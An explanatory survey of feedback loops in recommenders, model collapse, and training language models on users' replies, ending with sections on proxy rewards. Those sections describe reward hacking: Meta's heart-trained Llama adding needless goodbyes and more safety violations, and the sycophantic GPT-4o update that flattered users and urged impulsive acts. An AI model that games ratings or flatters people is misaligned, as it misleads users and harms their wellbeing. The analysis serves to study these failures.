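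Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, added the missing control, a recommender that made recommendations in the usual way but learned from the outcomes of randomly chosen pairs of users and items. If the loop caused homogenisation, this recommender should have produced less of it. It did so in a simulation based on real film ratings, but it produced more in their version of Chaney's simulation, so the loop there was, if anything, making users less alike. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

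### What newer and live evidence adds

More recent simulations have used more realistic data and regular retraining, but their results seem to conflict on whether feedback loops narrow what each user consumes. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), which uses purchase records, found that the loop broadened what each person bought while concentrating total demand on fewer products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that the diversity of each person's consumption fell over time with every recommender and dataset tested.

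Each person's purchases can become more varied while total demand narrows. If ten shoppers each buy a different brand, and a recommender then persuades all of them to buy the same three, each shopper's variety triples while the number of brands sold falls from ten to three. The studies may disagree about individuals because they make different comparisons. In the 2026 simulations, how readily users followed recommendations mainly affected the starting level of diversity, and diversity declined over time either way. A study comparing heavier and lighter users of recommendations could therefore find a gain in diversity and miss the decline.

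A live test at Zalando gives some support for popularity amplification. Removing the effect of position from the ranking model lowered the average popularity of the top six items. Dzhoha and colleagues also found that interactions spread across more of the catalogue, as the share of items accounting for a fixed part of all interactions grew by 3.1%. They attribute the original skew towards popular items to a loop in which highly placed items get more clicks and so stay highly placed. However, the changes are small, and the test compared two models without following either through many rounds of retraining.

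*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) also gives evidence of something like lock-in. It reports a field experiment in which an intervention forced a recommender to take in new, informative data about its users. The paper argues that systems tuned for short-term engagement can get stuck with wrong estimates of users' tastes, and that the new data let this system correct its estimates. This is the crossword problem on a real platform, although the evidence for the mechanism is less direct than in a simulation, where the researcher knows the users' true tastes.

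Other findings go against the simulations. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) cites an experiment by Holtz and colleagues (2020) in which personalised recommendations raised engagement and spread total consumption over more products than non-personalised ones did. This is less surprising if the non-personalised version showed everyone the same list. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, which found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers on Facebook.

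Even a very large experiment may not isolate the effect of a feedback loop. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* reports a main experiment with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, some kept a frozen algorithm while others got every improvement Netflix made. The design is good for measuring how better recommendations affect the concentration of viewing, but the two groups had different algorithms as well as different feedback. To isolate feedback, a platform would have to run the same algorithm in both groups and train one copy on randomly chosen items, as Krauth and colleagues did in simulation.

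The evidence that feedback loops distort what a system learns about its items is fairly strong, since it assumes only that people can't click on things they never see. The evidence that loops make people's choices more alike is mixed. The claim that loops change people's underlying tastes has the least support, because it is hard to tell from a click log whether people's tastes changed or only the items they were shown.

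### Adjusting for the loop

An operator that records its propensities can remove some of the distortion by reweighting. Krauth and colleagues point out that past outcomes affect new recommendations only through the current model, so their *causal adjustment for feedback loops* (CAFL) is in effect inverse propensity scoring with a different logging policy for each round.

One complication is that many recommenders never show a user the same item twice, so its propensity drops to zero after the first time. CAFL handles this by reusing the outcome that the system already has. In the simplest case, with one recommendation per round and no repeats, the relative weight of an outcome is

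w = (t − s)/(N − s) + (N − t)/[(N − s)(N − s + 1) · p],

where N is the number of possible pairs of a user and an item, s is the round in which the system recommended this pair, t is the number of rounds so far, and p is the probability it gave to the pair in round s.

Suppose there are 100 pairs, so the average probability in the first round is 0.01. If the system recommended a pair in the first round with probability 0.02, that pair's weight after ten rounds is 0.55; if the probability was 0.005, the weight is 1.91. After 90 rounds, the weights are 0.95 and 1.10. They approach 1 because the log then contains nearly every pair, which leaves little selection bias to correct.

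In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. An earlier correction reduced it to 1.90, and giving popular items less weight reduced it to 1.99. In most of the other tests, a model that learned from randomly chosen items still performed better than CAFL.

Like any reweighting method, CAFL needs correct propensities, though each user-item pair needs a chance of appearing in at least one round, not every round. It also assumes that recommending one item doesn't affect the response to another in the same round, and that a user would respond to an item the same way whenever it appeared. This last assumption rules out the changes in taste that Jiang and colleagues studied. Krauth and colleagues suggest replacing the model of users with one that varies over time, but that requires specifying how tastes change. In its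 basic form, CAFL corrects for a model's influence on which data the operator collects, but not for its influence on users.

### Training on a model's own text

A model's outputs can also become training data directly. *Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can follow when each generation of a model trains on text or images produced by the previous one. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who describe two stages. In the early stage the model loses rare cases, and in the late stage its outputs become narrow and no longer resemble the original data.

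Rare cases disappear by chance. If a word makes up one in a thousand words of a model's output, a sample of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of not containing it. A simple model that learns word frequencies from a sample without the word will give it a probability of zero, so it can't reappear in any later generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that the time until a model forgets a word is roughly proportional to how often the word appeared in the original text.

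This assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that in practice data accumulate, with new text added to the old, and that keeping the original data avoids the collapse. To see why, suppose each generation estimates an average from n numbers, then generates n new numbers around its estimate. If the new numbers replace the old ones, every generation adds the same amount of error variance, so after 100 generations the variance is 100 times what it was at the start. If the numbers accumulate, generation k's new error affects only 1/k of the data, so it adds only 1/k² as much variance. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the original variance, which never exceeds 1.65 times.

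*Position* (2025), a paper on the collapse debate, points out that the error stays bounded when data accumulates even though the share of real data falls towards zero, so a fixed share is not necessary. *Context Collapse*, however, describes a proof that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay bounded without continuing to shrink as the dataset grows. Much of the dispute seems to be about which of these outcomes to call "collapse".

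Checking the generated data can also change the result. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked much better than unverified data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset. A verifier helps because it adds information the model lacked, such as whether a program passes its tests. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that, in linear regression, the benefit of a round of retraining depends on the verifier's bias, how strictly it filters, and the amount of synthetic data. A verifier that wrongly rejects unusual but correct answers would remove the same rare cases that model collapse removes.

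## Users' replies as a training signal for language models

In a chat log, the context is the conversation so far, the action is the model's answer, and the outcome is whatever the user does next, which is often to write another message. That message can contain far more information than a click. For example, the reply "I said size 9" identifies the mistake and describes a better answer. Such replies partly overcome the limits of bandit feedback, because they add information about an answer the model didn't give.

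Users' replies are unlabelled, and their meaning depends on what came before. "Great, now do March" probably means approval, "thanks anyway" probably doesn't, and a question about something else could mean either. Many conversations end without a reply, so someone who got what they wanted and someone who gave up can leave identical logs. Even in WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 real ChatGPT conversations that researchers selected for signs of feedback, about 6,000 have no second message from the user. Rating buttons need less interpretation and can serve directly as rewards, but few people press them.

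Real users' replies are also vaguer than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model check whether the first reply to each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it diagnosed a problem. Replies met all four conditions for 97.0% of tasks in a log with simulated users and 50.4% in a log with real users. The real log came from a dataset built around feedback, so the share in ordinary chats is probably lower. Many of the experiments below use simulated users, which is a reason to expect smaller gains in practice.

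### Sorting replies into approval and complaint

The simplest method is to have a second model classify each reply as approval or complaint, then fine-tune the main model on the answers that users approved. Fine-tuning makes every token of those answers more likely, so the classification matters a lot. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on the WildFeedback answers regardless of how users had replied. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Older models had written some of the WildFeedback answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

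In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built several versions of a model, here called a reader, to sort users' replies. For one version, a large model labelled about 110,000 replies, mostly from public dialogues, and a small model was trained to reproduce its probabilities. The reader scores a reply as 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (one part wrong), 0 (wrong) or unclear. It also marks a reply as unclear when its confidence is below a threshold, and the system does not learn from unclear replies. Kongsilp set the threshold so that at most 3% of complaints would be mistaken for approval. As a result, the reader scored only 30% of replies.

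Using a larger model to interpret replies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For a later version, the large model wrote examples of difficult replies and then labelled them. It classified about half of the politely unhappy replies and half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

Classifying a user's reply as a "yes" or "no" discards most of what the reply says, even when the label is correct. For example, "I said size 9" is labelled "no", and the failed answer is left out of the training data, along with the user's information about how to fix it.

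### Preference pairs from corrections

A correction can instead produce a pair of answers, the original and a better version. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ] ),

where y⁺ is the better answer, y⁻ is the original, π_ref is the model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the original.

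Users who complain about an answer rarely write a better one themselves. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system in which a language model turns the complaint into short rules. If a user says that a news report about a study is too technical and leaves out the study's social impact, the rules are to write in a plain news style and to emphasise real-world effects. The model then revises its answer to follow the rules.

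Training on all of these pairs often lowered the models' scores. Wang and colleagues tested two models on four groups of tasks from MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback. Models trained with DPO scored below the original model in five of the eight comparisons, once by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale. Fine-tuning on the revised answers also lowered five of the eight scores.

A surprising complaint may contain information the model lacks, or it may be wrong, and the model can't distinguish the two. UNO estimates how surprising a complaint is by having the model predict the rules without the log, then measuring how far its prediction is from the rules in the complaint. Suppose half of all complaints are sound, and sound ones are nine times as likely as unsound ones to be unsurprising. By Bayes' rule, only 10% of the unsurprising complaints are unsound. If sound and unsound complaints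 are equally likely to be very surprising, half of the very surprising ones are unsound.

UNO therefore groups similar tasks and trains directly on the pairs only in groups where complaints are mostly unsurprising. The drawback is that the system learns most directly from the complaints that contain the least new information. For the other groups, UNO trains a critic to predict what users would complain about, and the unchanged model uses these predictions to revise its draft. This beat the untrained model in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

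Another objection to pairs, from Li and colleagues, is that a model asked to fix one fact will often change the style and structure too. Training then rewards all of those changes, although the user asked for only one.

### Hindsight distillation

A model can often identify what it should have done once the user's reply is in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use the model with the reply as a teacher for the same model without it, which avoids writing a new answer.

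The method divides each conversation into triples (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, y is the answer, and o is the user's next message. For each triple, the model calculates the probability of every token in y in the ordinary way. It then does so again with o added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. No new text is generated in this step. The difference for token i is

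A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i),

where y_<i is the part of the answer before that token. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but gives it only 0.06 when the objection is added to its context. Then A_i is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to continue past "YES". The probability of "YES" itself needn't fall, so the update can be much more precise than rejecting the whole answer.

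The same update follows from minimising

L(θ) = Σ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π̄_θ(· | x, o, y_<i) ), summed over the tokens of y,

where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and the bar means that the teacher stays fixed during the update. In expectation, the two forms give the same update if the current model wrote y.

WildChat is a log of real ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 generated the answers. The log doesn't include the models' token probabilities, so the importance weights from the section on corrections can't be calculated. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied the loss to the logged answers anyway and accepted the resulting bias.

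They trained on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that had a follow-up, which gave about 50,000 triples. WildFeedback keeps only about 3% of WildChat, so they also trained a copy on 14,000 random WildChat conversations. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Before training | Conversations selected for feedback | Random conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
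| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from selected conversations are modest but consistent, and they shrink or disappear with random conversations. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but lost 1.2 on maths and coding, so the method may depend on how well a model interprets users' replies.

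The theoretical case is weaker than the experiments. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden reward. One assumption is that a model given the user's reply infers which answer came before it, as a Bayesian would. But a complaint about length is most likely to follow a long answer, so Bayesian inference would make long answers *more* probable. The method seems to work because the prompt tells the model to treat the reply as guidance rather than as evidence of what the earlier answer was.

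Irrelevant replies did little harm in the examples examined. When a user followed a request for an email with an arithmetic question, the values of A_i were close to zero. A change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive values, as if it were mild approval. This could be a problem if users often change the subject because they have given up.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, because the method doesn't distinguish between benign and hostile feedback.

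*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss but replaces the single reply with general lessons. A model reads records of its past attempts and writes rules and strategies. A copy with these notes in its prompt then teaches a copy without them. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 7.5% of the test puzzles at first and 21.4% after training on its notes. Training on the raw records instead gave only 7.8%.

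On another game, Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B improved more with its own notes (from 7.3% to 31.1%) than with notes from the stronger Qwen3-4B (to 22.7%). However, both tests used small text games with no human users. The game's feedback on whether a move had hit a wall or reached the goal was always correct, and people's replies are less reliable.

### How far a correction should reach

A clear and correct complaint may still apply only to the task at hand. Suppose someone asks for a 100-word explanation of inflation and gets 150 words. They reply that it is too long, that they would like an example about rent, and that they also need a birthday message for a colleague. The model should learn to keep to word limits, but not to mention rent whenever someone asks about economics. The request for a birthday message gives no evidence about how good the explanation was.

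Li and colleagues make this distinction exact. Let V(x) be the set of answers that fully meet the request x, and let V(x; c) be those that also satisfy one part c of the reply. The part is a

- *Fix* if V(x; c) = V(x), because every fully valid answer already had to satisfy it;
- *Spec* if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty, because it chooses among valid answers;
- *Null* if it gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, as with a new or contradictory request.

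Qwen3-8B sorted the parts of real users' replies this way and labelled 19.4% Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. If those labels are roughly right, only about a fifth of the parts justified a change to the model's default behaviour. Hindsight distillation on the whole reply doesn't separate these parts.

Their system, SLIFT, trains two *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. The first learns from the Fix parts by hindsight distillation, with a second term in the loss that penalises drifting from the original model:

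loss = KL(new model ‖ original model with the Fix parts) + λ · KL(new model ‖ original model),

averaged over the tokens of the logged answer. The second adapter learns from the Spec parts. It looks at a task and a draft answer and either leaves the draft alone or says what to change.

On MemoryBench, Qwen3-8B scored 49.2 before training and 49.6 after hindsight distillation on whole replies. It scored 51.9 with the first adapter alone and 55.9 with both. The second adapter needs many examples of leaving a draft unchanged. When Li and colleagues removed those examples for another model, Ministral3-14B, its IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6.

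Training on real logs produced smaller gains, raising Ministral's win rate against the logged answers to new queries by only about one point. The sorting also distinguishes between tasks but not between users. Using metric units might be right for one user in every future conversation but wrong for most others, and neither adapter handles preferences specific to one user.

### Learning from what users keep

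Programmers often correct an assistant by changing its code, without writing a reply. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tencent system of the same name that learns from the code that remains when they have finished. For code completion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor when the assistant makes a suggestion. It tracks the gap between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats whatever is in the gap as the correct completion.

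That text may be much longer than the suggestion the programmer needed, so a larger model cuts it down to the next logical piece. Another check removes faulty code and secrets such as passwords. Echo also keeps some examples where the model should have suggested nothing, about one for every ten others in a training set of 50,000. It then fine-tunes the completion model on this set.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team was improving its filters throughout, so the increase reflects the whole pipeline, not just more data. Among external users, acceptance was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with Echo. A model can raise its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the assistant's share of all code also rose, from 36.1% to 40.6%.

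Final code needs less interpretation than a polite message, but it isn't always good code; Dong and colleagues note that it may be a temporary workaround. And when a programmer accepts a suggestion unchanged, the "correction" is the model's own text, so training on it recreates the feedback loop described in the previous section.

### Nightly updates over weeks and months

Most of these experiments cover one or two rounds of training, but Kongsilp's study followed 127 simulated "lives" for between 14 days and a year. Each life was a model that worked by day and trained every night. All used Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

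Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day the model tried to buy products for 30 requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts should become training examples, and that night the model trained on these and on recent examples from earlier days. Every morning the model took a test on 50 other requests, scored from 0 to 100 by how well its purchases matched them. An attempt counted as a failure if its reward was below half of the maximum.

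Kongsilp compared five judges, using five runs for each. With a user who reacted plainly to the result, the average scores after 14 days were:

| Judge | What it used | Score on day 14 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True outcome | The benchmark's own reward | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction, never misread | 42 |
| Separate reader, first version | The request and the user's reaction | 40 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
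| The model itself, with the reply | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |

One of the runs in which the model judged itself crashed and isn't included. The reader's score comes from a second experiment with the same user. Models that didn't train scored 14.

The models that judged their own work improved quickly and then declined. Those that didn't see the user's reply averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. Kongsilp ran the version with the reply for a year in five new runs, which ended at an average of 5, while a single run with the true outcome ended at 61. Three other adapter designs, meant to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.

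A different problem arose with a more realistic user, who might thank the assistant for trying, settle for a poor product or leave without a word. With the second version of the reader, two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In one case the model had bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" before leaving. The reader gave this the top score, with a confidence of 0.92, so the model trained on a failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

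The third version scores a reply only after checking that it is a clear verdict on the result. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints scored as successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70% before. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 for models trained on true outcomes. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

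The four good runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used the true outcome. This shortage could explain the decline, although runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons and held their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, but hasn't yet done so.

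Across 97 of the 14-day runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation ρ = −0.81). As Kongsilp points out, this is partly circular, because a collapsed model has only its failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since the models all started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

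Learning is probably less fragile than the WebShop results suggest. The untrained model completed a purchase on only 19% of test requests. Training on true outcomes raised this to 99%, but the quality of the purchases hardly changed. The models were mostly learning to press the "Buy" button, so one lesson in which buying nothing counted as success could undo nearly all of the gain, which might not happen so easily with a subtler skill.

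### What the user could see

The other benchmark, τ²-bench, tests customer service agents, which change bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. About 80% of the conversations that the third reader accepted were failures, even though it correctly interpreted the customers as satisfied. In one, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent didn't do it, and the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed.

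After 30 days of using the reader to judge success, the larger model's success rate on all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. When the true outcome was used instead, it fell to 13%, but with three runs each, the difference between 4% and 13% isn't statistically significant. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other kinds. On airline tasks alone the difference is clear, with 35% success using the true outcome and 2% using the reader.

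The principle behind this result is that a reaction carries no information that the user lacked. If success affects the reply only through what the user saw, then for any given request

I(success; reply) ≤ I(success; what the user saw),

where I is *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose an agent completes 20% of its tasks, the conversation looks the same either way, and customers thank it 90% of the time. Then 20% of the thanked attempts are successes, exactly as among all attempts, and keeping only the thanked ones achieves nothing. A better reader or a million more customers wouldn't change that.

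Users' reactions can even be more favorable after failed tasks than after completed ones. Before any training, the reader found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones, which made approval a useful signal. For airline tasks, it found approval after 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. The agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers presumably liked that less than having the agent break the rules.

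This limit doesn't depend on model size, but the measured effects might. Kongsilp tested only small models, and larger ones may judge their own work better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp, the study's only author, also designed the WebShop user. The third reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the polite give-up that the second reader had failed on. The judges also weren't perfectly comparable, because with every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at rejected WebShop tasks and was trained on the resulting preference pairs.

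Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. The customers on τ²-bench could not check their results, and neither can researchers who miss an error in an assistant's analysis. A system could also wait for later events, such as a returned product or a cancelled booking, which may reveal a failure the user couldn't see at the time.

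## Proxy outcomes and how models learn to exploit them

A perfect estimate of the wrong outcome still trains the wrong behaviour. Most logged outcomes are *proxy outcomes*, which an operator can measure and uses in place of the one that matters. If r is the proxy and u is the outcome that matters, every policy has two values:

V_r(π) = the average of r when π chooses the actions

V_u(π) = the average of u when π chooses the actions.

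Reweighting and exploration improve the estimate of V_r. They do nothing about the gap between V_r and V_u, because the log doesn't contain u.

Suppose a chatbot can answer in a confident or a cautious style. Users approve of 75% of the confident answers and 70% of the cautious ones, but only 70% of the confident answers are correct, compared with 80% of the cautious ones. The operator picks the style at random and gets a rating for every answer, so there is no selection bias. With a million ratings per style, training on approval will favour the confident style. With only 100 ratings per style, the cautious style would get the higher approval rate by chance about a fifth of the time, so collecting more ratings makes training more likely to favour the less accurate style.

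*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to cheat, because training makes any behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, including behaviour that earned it for the wrong reason.

### Engagement and stated preference

On social feeds, researchers can compare a proxy directly with what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said of each one whether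 they wanted to see tweets like it.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so it increased engagement even though users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. An operator who checked only the overall average would have concluded that engagement was a weak but acceptable proxy.

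The political tweets that the algorithm chose expressed much more anger (0.75 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side afterwards. Readers reported that the algorithm's choices made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms test whether users come back.

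The researchers then ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Stated preference is also a proxy, then, if the aim includes a less hostile public debate. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets avoided most of this problem, but only because the researchers added a value judgment that didn't come from the clicks or the ratings.

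The re-ranking was exploratory, and the algorithm had picked about half of the small pool of tweets. A platform choosing from millions of tweets might find civil posts from the other side that people want to see. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its language model, Llama, to get more hearts.

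Hearts were a reasonable proxy because they are easy to interpret and new users who gave more of them were more likely to return. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. However, people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

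Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts from up to ten turns of conversation. They used a million examples and raised the share of hearts to 10% so that the model had enough hearts to learn from. They then scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the scores and changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests.

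Meta next trained three versions of a larger Llama model. The training gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3 in all three, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered about a million live prompts.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
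| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a score of this kind has no natural zero. The difference in scores is more useful. Meta trained the helpfulness model on pairs of answers, modelling the chance that an expert prefers the first answer as σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function. The drop of 0.25 at the higher weight therefore means that experts would prefer the original version's answer roughly 56% of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss.

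Safety violations may have risen because users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes gave good refusals lower scores. Filtering such cases out of the reward model's training data barely helped.

People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore made the model say goodbye more often, even when users weren't leaving. It answered one greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said goodbye turn after turn. "Bye! Sending Love!" became the typical phrase. Both heart-trained versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions.

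However, the farewells can explain only a small part of the gain. Their share of responses rose by about 2 percentage points, and if each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they added about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Some of that may be a real improvement, since people may prefer a warmer companion. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so training on it would do little to improve accuracy.

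The predictions were still fairly accurate after training. Average predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error of the live results. Meta had a good estimate of V_r, and the problem was the difference between hearts and helpfulness.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

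OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Tests of single changes could miss this. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.08 towards flattery. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 0.12 higher. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

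Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model offline in areas including maths, coding, chat and personality, with generally good results. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. Users seemed to like the model in a small A/B test. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users' ratings favour flattery, a model that learned to flatter from those ratings will also score well in a test that uses them.

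Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The Decoder, summarising New York Times reporting, adds that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

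OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27. It changed the model's system prompt that night and restored the earlier model over the following day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and in it the company promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests looked good.

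A controlled experiment supports the explanation that users rate flattery highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and half of them got a sycophantic version. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic version judged themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, found the same pattern.

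To reduce sycophancy in its next major model, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

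When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, thousands of people protested, and OpenAI restored access. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts from the protest, about 27% of which showed signs of emotional attachment to the model. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so the protesters were defending a different version. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain. One man credited the model with talking him out of suicide, while a lawsuit alleged that it had coached another user towards it. The report attributes both the model's popularity and its harm to the emotional bonds it built by mirroring and encouraging people. If that is right, OpenAI could not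 have told from the model's popularity whether it was helping or harming users.

### Composer and the discarded failures

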